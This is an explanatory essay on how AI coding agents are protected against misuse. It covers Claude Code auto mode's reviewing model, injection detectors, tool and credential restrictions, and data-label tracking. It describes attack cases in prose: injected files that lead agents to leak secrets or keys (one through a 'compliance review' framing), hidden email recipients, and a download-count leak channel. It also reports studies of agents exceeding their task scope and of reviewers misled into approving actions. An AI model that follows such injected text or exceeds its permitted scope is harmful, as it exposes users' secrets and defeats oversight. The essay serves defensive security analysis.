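Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts with a reviewing model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many calls never reach this reviewer. The harness allows read-only tools, and it allows edits inside the project because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control. It also follows the user's narrow standing rules but suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

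The reviewer handles the remaining calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes all tool outputs and everything else the agent wrote, so the agent's justifications can't influence the review. If the agent follows an instruction in a file to send the project's secrets to a web address, the reviewer receives a call that the user never requested, without the file's instruction to make it.

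The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks the call, the model looks at the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

| Set of actions | What Anthropic measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
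| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic considers the 17 per cent figure the most honest because it comes from real sessions. That is about nine of 52 cases, so the 95 per cent Wilson interval is roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

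In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", for instance, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may try a safer approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user, or stops if no user is present.

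#### Later results

Anthropic made auto mode the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026 and published new test results. It had hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a general coding study and replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Only six of the commands that testers refused got past auto mode, so using both would have raised the number stopped only to 943. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual.

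Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, and the reviewer improved on those too.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the test is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of auto mode's protection. The attacks also reached the agents through a browser connection rather than repository files.

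#### An independent test

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, report much worse results. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old branches. Each agent sometimes tried to change things outside the task's permitted scope. Its reviewer approved 54 per cent of these actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex.

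The reviewers often had no way to know the right answer. One user asked for the deletion of old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets and didn't say whose files the agent could delete. The benchmark allowed only the user's own. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke rules like this one, which appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

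| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved, without and with the rules | Permitted actions blocked, without and with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20–26% | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Replacing the reviewers with stronger models did not consistently help. This suggests that a reviewing model works better with written rules than alone. Agents given the rules also proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 new runs. But these rules came from the benchmark's answers and were complete, which a developer's instructions seldom are. Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the reviewer.

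### What a reviewing model needs to see

A reviewer can judge an action only from the description it receives. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill gave 15 models from nine companies 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. Each model judged every request in three forms: the agent's own account of the action; a card that software built from the actual tool call, with the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted; and the same card without the explanation.

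In one approval request, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a hidden copy to an attacker's address and didn't mention it in its description of the email. All 15 models approved the email when they read that description but refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

The models caught 30 per cent of all the harmful requests when they read the agent's account, and 98 per cent when they read the card with the explanation. They also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests on the card, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages and the models refused to let the agent send it. Without those refusals, the false alarm rate would have been about 2 per cent.

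Removing the agent's explanation from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. The models had failed because they had only the agent's account. Once they could compare a false explanation with the facts, it had little effect on their decisions. Anthropic still has reason to remove the agent's text, because its reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and tool outputs.

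#### Commands whose effects lie elsewhere

A card built from the tool call shows an email's recipients. But neither the card nor a human approval prompt shows what a project's script will do when a command runs it. Anthropic's reviewer can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the code appears in an earlier tool call. It can't examine a script that came with the project, and a stranger can change such a script through a pull request.

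Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Under auto mode, 62.7 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, Caper, the figure fell to 6.9 per cent. Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model, so the test compares the designs and does not measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it.

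Caper runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files it changed and which connections it attempted, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses, Caper discards the copy's changes. In a separate version outside Claude Code, the reviewer without a report blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe counterparts of dangerous tasks because it couldn't tell the two apart. With the report, it blocked 1.0 per cent of the safe counterparts and 84.3 per cent of the harmful commands. Malicious code could still detect the trial run and delay its harmful actions until afterwards, but neither of the study's benchmarks tested this.

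### Injection detectors

A reviewing model judges what the agent is about to do, whereas an injection detector examines what the agent is about to read. GitLab's detector, from the security company HiddenLayer, has three settings:

| Setting | What happens to suspicious text |
|---|---|
| No checks | GitLab does not scan the text or send it to an outside company |
| Log only (the default on GitLab.com) | GitLab records the result, and the agent reads the text anyway |
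| Interrupt | GitLab blocks the attempt |

Under the default, a detector that correctly flags the stranger's issue in Ana's project does not prevent the leak, because the agent has already received the instruction. The detector's record may help an investigator afterwards.

False alarms may help explain GitLab's choice. As with human approval, if attacks are rare, even a detector that seldom flags ordinary text could, under "Interrupt", stop far more legitimate work than attacks.

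Anthropic takes a middle course in auto mode, where its detector lets suspicious text through but adds a warning that tells the agent to keep to the user's request. A false alarm then does little harm, though the agent can still ignore the warning. None of these settings helps when the detector misses the attack, and the detectors in Maloyan and Namiot's survey usually missed attacks once attackers adapted. GitLab says its guardrails "do not eliminate all vulnerabilities".

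### Whether an attacker can mislead the reviewer

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that using one model to guard another creates a circular dependency, because a stranger's text that can manipulate the agent may manipulate the reviewer too. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, the reviewing model in OpenAI's Codex, into approving commands, and say they do not expect such a system to give firm guarantees.

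Trębacz and colleagues also report that Auto-review caught 99.3 per cent of synthetic injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Trajectory Labs' test of Codex suggests a weaker defence. The chance that an attack succeeds is

*P*(agent follows it) × *P*(reviewer lets it through, if the agent follows it)

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with no reviewer and 5.83 per cent with Auto-review. If the agent was equally likely to follow the attacks in both cases, about 31 per cent of those it followed still succeeded with Auto-review. Some of these may never have reached the reviewer, because Auto-review checks only actions that would leave Codex's sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version.

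Anthropic answers the objection by keeping the attacker's text away from the reviewer, so the attacker can influence the reviewer only through the agent's tool calls. This is a good defense against text that addresses the reviewer directly, such as a claim that the user has already approved the action. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, does read tool outputs, in shortened form. But the Trajectory Labs results can't show that Anthropic's design is safer, because Anthropic's models resisted almost every attack even without a reviewer.

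Withholding tool outputs also removes facts that the reviewer may need. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier output. Yang and colleagues tested this with a common review procedure and several models. Even when the request stated whose jobs the agent could cancel, the reviewers approved 60 per cent of the out-of-scope cancellations without the earlier outputs, compared with 4 per cent with them. Across all tasks, the outputs helped only when the request stated the rules, which may be why Anthropic saw no benefit from including the outputs.

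Software can supply some of these facts without passing on the whole output. Auto mode's reviewer is now given information about whether a code change is going to a public or private repository, and Caper reports which files a command changed. A list of facts gives an attacker less opportunity to persuade the reviewer than a web page does, though file names and changed lines can still contain text the attacker wrote.

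GitLab recommends a similar separation for the agents themselves. One agent reads a merge request and writes a summary, and another posts the review without seeing the original. The attacker's text could still lead the first agent to copy a secret into its summary, and the second would then publish it without having read any malicious instruction. GitLab's diagram leaves out this possibility and shows the attack stopping at the first agent.

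An attacker also doesn't need to mislead the reviewer when the user seems to have requested the action. Ana asked the agent to look into a bug, and a reply on the issue is a normal result. A reviewer like Anthropic's would at least see the code in the comment and the earlier call that opened a file in C. It could stop the leak if it recognised that Ana's request did not cover publishing that code. Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from errors in this kind of judgement.

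## What restricting tools, credentials and network access achieves

Approval works only if a person or a model judges the action correctly. Restrictions on tools, credentials and network access don't need that judgement. If a review job has no tool for running commands, an attacker who persuades the model to request one gains nothing. If the runner holds no publishing token, no wording in an issue can extract it. Together, the restrictions limit what the agent can do to

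*tools the harness offers* ∩ *operations the credentials allow* ∩ *files and addresses the sandbox permits*

Restricting an agent's tools, credentials and network access limits the actions a misled model can take. This stops any attack that needs an action outside those limits, even if the attacker fully controls the model's output. It doesn't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions, such as leaking data through the comment the agent is supposed to write. The restrictions also have to cover every route to a file or address, and several flaws that became known in 2026 involved a route they didn't cover.

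### Restrictions tested on review pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues tested several restrictions on GitInject's live pipelines, using the nine attacks that arrive in pull requests but not the two that arrive in issues. To measure how much the restrictions hindered ordinary work, they added five routine review tasks, such as checking whether a change fixes a vulnerability. They ran every attack and task five times under each restriction.

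| Restriction | Attacks left, of 9 | Tasks completed, of 5 | Which attacks still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | All |
| Repository token not stored on disk | 6 | 5 | Four misleading reviews, theft of Google's model key, inflated bill |
| Fewer tools | 5 | 4 | Four misleading reviews, inflated bill |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 4 | Token theft and misleading review through the description, inflated bill |
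| Agent may advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | All |
| Author filter (trusted contributors only) | 0 | 4 | None in this set |
| Token not stored, fewer tools, Markdown removed | 2 | 4 | Misleading review through the description, inflated bill |
| The same combination plus the author filter | 0 | 3 | None in this set |

The only restriction without a drawback is a one-line setting that stops GitHub's checkout step from leaving the repository's access token on the runner's disk. It prevents three of the thefts. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the checkout step, with or without an AI agent. The setting doesn't protect Google's model key, which the Gemini CLI keeps in its own process.

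Taking away shell commands also stops the theft of that key, but the agent can then no longer do the one task that needs a shell. Removing Markdown files stops all six attacks that rely on an instruction file, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewer. Other formats can carry guidance too. The Gemini CLI loads custom commands from TOML files, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript, though Isbarov and colleagues did not test these as routes for an attack. They point out that the vendor decides which files an agent trusts and adds more over time, so a project's list of files to remove will go out of date.

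For projects that accept outside contributions, the researchers recommend combining the token setting, fewer tools and the removal of Markdown. Adding the author filter stops the two remaining attacks, but only by refusing automated review to outsiders. With the filter alone, all nine attacks also failed, and the agent completed four tasks, one more than with the full combination. The other restrictions therefore added no protection against this set of attacks once the filter was in place. They would still matter for an attack outside the set, such as one that uses an instruction file someone merged before the filter was in place.

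An attacker can inflate the owner's bill by requesting a long answer in a pull request, since the model needs no tools to write one. Only the author filter prevents this. Isbarov and colleagues project that 100 such pull requests would cost the owner between $32 and $111. A size check before the model runs would reduce the cost, but owners would have to build it themselves.

Because all these figures count selected scenarios, they show which kinds of attack a restriction affects but not how likely an attack on a real project is to succeed.

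### Why a misleading review survives

Four of the five attacks that remain after tool restriction corrupt the reviewer's judgement. In the example with the flawed token comparison, an instruction file had told Claude not to flag the flaw. Tool restriction works by blocking actions, but the agent's only actions here are reading the change and posting a comment, which the owner wants it to do. The harm comes from the comment not mentioning the flaw.

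Removing the agent's permission to merge leaves the decision to a maintainer, but it doesn't correct the agent's review. A maintainer who trusts the favourable comment may still merge the flawed code. Filtering pull requests by the files they change is also easy to evade, because the attacker can include an ordinary code change alongside the instruction file.

Restricting what the agent reads works better than restricting what it can do. Keeping the contributor's instruction file from the AI reviewer prevents three of the four misleading reviews. The fourth came through the pull request's description, which a reviewer usually needs to read, and it worked on the Codex and Gemini workflows. Isbarov and colleagues conclude that projects that must accept outside contributions still need a person to review changes the AI has approved, or should use the agent only for advice.

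### Secrets inside the agent's process

Restricting one tool may leave the same secret readable through another. In June 2026, Microsoft described such a gap in Anthropic's GitHub action. The action could run shell commands in a sandbox with secrets removed from their environment, and did so automatically when people without write access could start the agent. But the file-reading tool ran in the agent's own process, outside the sandbox. The agent could use it to read that process's environment, which held the key to Anthropic's model service and potentially other credentials.

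Microsoft confirmed the gap in a test workflow with the protection switched on. The injected text presented the request as a compliance review and told Claude to alter the key slightly before printing it. This bypassed both Claude's tendency not to reveal credentials and GitHub's scanner, which looks for known formats. Depending on the workflow's settings, an attacker could then have collected the key from a web request, an issue comment or the job's log. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking the file-reading tool from opening certain system files.

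Aonan Guan's attack on Copilot and the theft of Google's key from the Gemini CLI also relied on secrets that the vendors had hidden from the shell but left elsewhere on the machine. The token setting in GitInject worked so well because it removed the secret, which closes every route to it, including those that nobody thought of when choosing which files to block.

A model key is harder to remove, because the harness needs it to reach the model. A separate process on another machine could hold the key and add it to each request. Where that isn't practical, Microsoft advises limiting the damage a stolen key can do by giving every workflow its own key with minimal permissions and watching for unusual use. It also recommends following the Agents Rule of Two.

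### Code that runs before the sandbox

The setup script of a GitLab flow runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox's restrictions don't apply to it. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* lists what the script can find in its environment, including the composite token, a git password and a token for GitLab's agent service. The script could send these credentials to an outside server, whereas commands inside the sandbox can by default reach only the GitLab installation.

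Changing the setup script requires write access to the project's configuration file, so a stranger's merge request has no effect until someone merges it. GitLab recommends protecting the main branch and requiring named reviewers to approve any change to this file. Those rules matter for the agent as well as for people, because a misled agent with the Developer role could slip a change to the script into a merge request about something else. If the reviewer missed it, the next person to start a flow would run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox.

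When earlier versions of Google's Gemini CLI ran unattended, they automatically trusted the project folder and loaded settings from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's unmerged pull request. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory of 24 April, warns that malicious settings could let an attacker run code on the machine. Google's entry in MITRE's public register of vulnerabilities, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), confirms that this code ran on the host before the sandbox started. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the highest possible severity. The attacker didn't need to mislead the model, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped.

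Google's advisory also covers a flaw that did depend on prompt injection. In the mode that skips approval prompts, the Gemini CLI ignored the owner's detailed list of permitted shell commands. An owner who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed any command, although the settings file still showed the restriction.

Version 0.39.1 of the Gemini CLI fixes both problems. It applies the list in that mode, and it loads a project's settings in unattended runs only if the owner has marked the folder as trusted. Google warns that the new rule may break existing pipelines. Owners can restore the old behaviour with one setting, but this brings back the danger in pipelines that handle strangers' pull requests and aren't secured in other ways. When the register published the entry in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

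### Permitted addresses as a way out

Network limits are usually allowlists of the addresses an agent may contact. An allowlist controls where the agent sends data but not what data it sends, so an attacker may be able to steal data through any permitted site that they can also use.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's advisory from June, describes a flaw in Claude Code. Its tool for fetching web pages treated the whole Hugging Face domain as approved, so requests to it skipped the permission prompt and the user's limits on tools. But outsiders can create repositories there, and the site counts downloads. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent leak a secret while only reading from a legitimate site. The agent would fetch files from the attacker's repositories in a pattern that encoded the secret, and the download counts would reveal the pattern.

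Attackers first had to get the agent to read their text, and the official record, MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), rates the flaw's severity as medium (6.0). Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.163. An earlier flaw in the same tool, described in OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), came from a faulty check of trusted domains, which allowed requests to attacker-controlled domains. Better domain-name checks can fix that kind of mistake, but they would not have helped with Hugging Face, because that request went to the approved domain.

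A shorter allowlist blocks sites the agent doesn't need, but a coding agent still has to reach the platform that hosts its code. Guan's attack on Copilot sent the stolen secrets out through that platform. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same limit for email. If a sandbox lets an agent send messages, an injected instruction can make the agent include private data in a message that looks plausible.

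In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection static limits of this kind give and what drawbacks they have. They ran an agent on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model outputs as soon as the attacker's text reaches it, so the results do not depend on how well the model resists injection. No one was available to approve the agent's actions.

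| Sandbox | Attacks that succeeded | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive: allows everything | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard: protects critical settings files, allows common sites | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict: files are read-only, only package registries are reachable | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |

The standard sandbox, which Kim and colleagues modelled on Claude Code's own settings, stopped most attacks even though the attacker controlled the model. All three successes came from one attack that wrote a settings file for the VS Code editor. The strict sandbox stopped every attack but left the agent almost unable to do terminal work, most of which involves changing files. The attacks targeted only the office and research tasks, so the test doesn't show how often they would succeed during terminal work.

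### Separate agents for reading and writing

Another way to restrict an agent is to divide its work between a reader and a writer, as GitLab's sample configuration does. The reader can open the merge request, read files and search the project but cannot post anything. The writer has a single tool, which posts a comment, and works from the reader's analysis. GitLab's diagram labels this arrangement "injection blocked".

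The split does block some attacks. An instruction hidden in the merge request can't make the reader post a comment or change the merge request, because the reader has no tool for either. It also can't make the writer open a file. But the reader's analysis still derives from the attacker's text, so it could describe flawed code as sound or contain a stolen secret, and the writer would publish either. The reader's prompt in the sample includes an instruction never to treat the merge request as instructions, but nothing enforces this. The writer's prompt also has a space for details of the merge request. The sample leaves it empty, but an owner who filled it with the merge request's description would give the attacker's text directly to the writer.

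*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter split than GitLab's, in which the model that reads outside text has no tools. That model returns its findings as named variables, and a planning model decides how to use them without reading the original text. The attacks supplied false data instead of commands, and the agent carried out the user's real request using that data. For example, an email might contain text that the model mistakes for a separate email from a trusted colleague.

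Without a defence, 49.1 per cent of these attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2. With the split, 25.0 per cent still succeeded, because the reading model extracted the wrong value and the planning model used it. Ordinary injected commands succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time even without a defence, so the test gives little evidence of how well the split stops them. The test does show that hostile text can control an agent's action through a reading model that has no tools.

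A split can also fail when the user tells the agent to follow a document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a test in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever the file requested, including the attacker's instructions.

GitLab's label is therefore accurate for a command that works only if the reader acts on it, but not for false or stolen content in the analysis. To stop such content, the system has to keep the analysis marked as coming from a stranger's merge request, even after the reader has rewritten it.

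### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL and FIDES, two research systems from 2025, separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. They also attach labels to data that stay with it as the agent uses it. Ordinary software checks the labels before allowing a tool call, so persuasive text can't change the result of the check.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any outside data. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin. If the program tries to send a private file to an address that came from a web page, a policy can block the tool call.

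FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are

*readers*(*x*) ∩ *readers*(*y*)

According to Kim and colleagues, this supports two kinds of policy. One permits an important action only if everything that influenced it came from trusted sources. The other permits data to leave only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy would stop the leak from Ana's project C, as would GitHub's secrecy labels if GitHub enforced them.

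#### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Choi and colleagues ran their false-data attacks against CaMeL in July 2026. CaMeL stopped all 108 in its strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, such as when an untrusted value decides which branch of the program runs. But the agent completed only 36.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5 per cent without a defence.

In CaMeL's normal mode, 23.1 per cent of the attacks succeeded, barely fewer than with the split alone. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug that removed the untrusted label when the reading model extracted a value, so the policy treated the attacker's data as safe. A limit outside the model can hold even when the model misjudges, but only if the code enforcing it is correct.

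*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off from November. Newly generated attacks succeeded 17.5 per cent of the time without a defence and 2.5 per cent with CaMeL, but CaMeL scored only 27.5 per cent for task completion. A text filter called PromptArmor let 7.5 per cent of the attacks through and scored 90 per cent for task completion, which seems a better trade-off. However, attackers who adapted their wording defeated most of the filters in Maloyan and Namiot's survey, whereas CaMeL's policies don't depend on recognising the wording.

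Part of the difficulty comes from planning in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of that output. Someone must therefore describe the output format of every tool, though only once per tool. Planning ahead is even harder in coding work, because a developer often can't know the next step until a test has failed and printed an error.

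Tracking may not inherently reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* also found that, with its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports that another system, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security on the same tests without completing fewer ordinary tasks.

#### Tracking data through shell commands

CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as one that sends email. Shell commands often have effects that are hard to predict, so Flowsh applies FIDES-style labels to the shell by watching what a command does.

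Flowsh runs each command in a sandbox and records the files it opens and the sites it contacts. The label for the command's output combines the labels of everything that might have influenced it:

*label of the output* = *agent's context* ⊔ *files opened* ⊔ *sites contacted*

where ⊔ keeps every restriction from each part. Flowsh holds changes to files in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the label permits. It has to check network requests before they leave, because it can't take them back. In the tests, a request could go ahead if all the inputs were trusted or if the destination was entitled to read them. The labels stay with the files, so a private file is still private when the agent opens it in a later session.

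Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh under the same conditions as the three sandboxes. They also tested a simple form of tracking, modeled on FIDES, that treats the output of every shell command as untrusted and secret.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Office and research tasks completed | Terminal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tracking | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| Flowsh | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

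Flowsh completed more terminal tasks than any other system that stopped every attack, and came close to the standard sandbox's 64.8 per cent. Its results varied widely between kinds of task, which its overall averages don't show. It completed all 18 office and research runs that used only trusted data, and all six that used untrusted but public data. It completed only six of the 27 that combined untrusted text with private data, as a coding agent does when it answers a stranger's issue while working on private code.

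Human approval recovers much of the loss. When Kim and colleagues added a reviewer who always decided correctly, Flowsh completed 21 of those 27 runs. Across all the office and research tasks, it needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, while the permissive sandbox needed 6.7 because it couldn't guarantee that any of its actions were safe. Real reviewers make mistakes, and Kim and colleagues have not tested whether Flowsh's information helps them decide. Flowsh also made completed tasks take 17 to 34 per cent longer and use 17 to 55 per cent more tokens.

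#### What the labels leave out

These results depend on correct labels. Kim and colleagues chose labels that suited each task, such as marking package registries as trusted. A tampered release like Cline's version 2.3.0 would have had the same trusted label as any other package from a registry.

Flowsh also gives each website a single label, so for shell commands it can't distinguish a public issue from a private repository on the same site. If Ana's company allowed GitLab to receive its private code, Flowsh would let a shell command post code from C on the public issue in A. If the company didn't allow this, Flowsh would block ordinary work with C on GitLab once the agent had read a stranger's text. Tools that label individual issues and files could avoid this problem, and Kim and colleagues used a separate program to label data from MCP servers this way.

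Even accurate labels record only where data came from and who may read it, not whether it is true. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that evaluations of both CaMeL and FIDES included a supposed attack in which the agent quoted hotel reviews containing the attacker's text. FIDES's designers considered this outside the scope of their policies. The misleading code review in GitInject poses the same problem. If the project is public, everyone may read the review, so a rule about who may read data permits it. A rule against posting any review influenced by untrusted text would block the misleading one, but also every honest review of an outsider's code.
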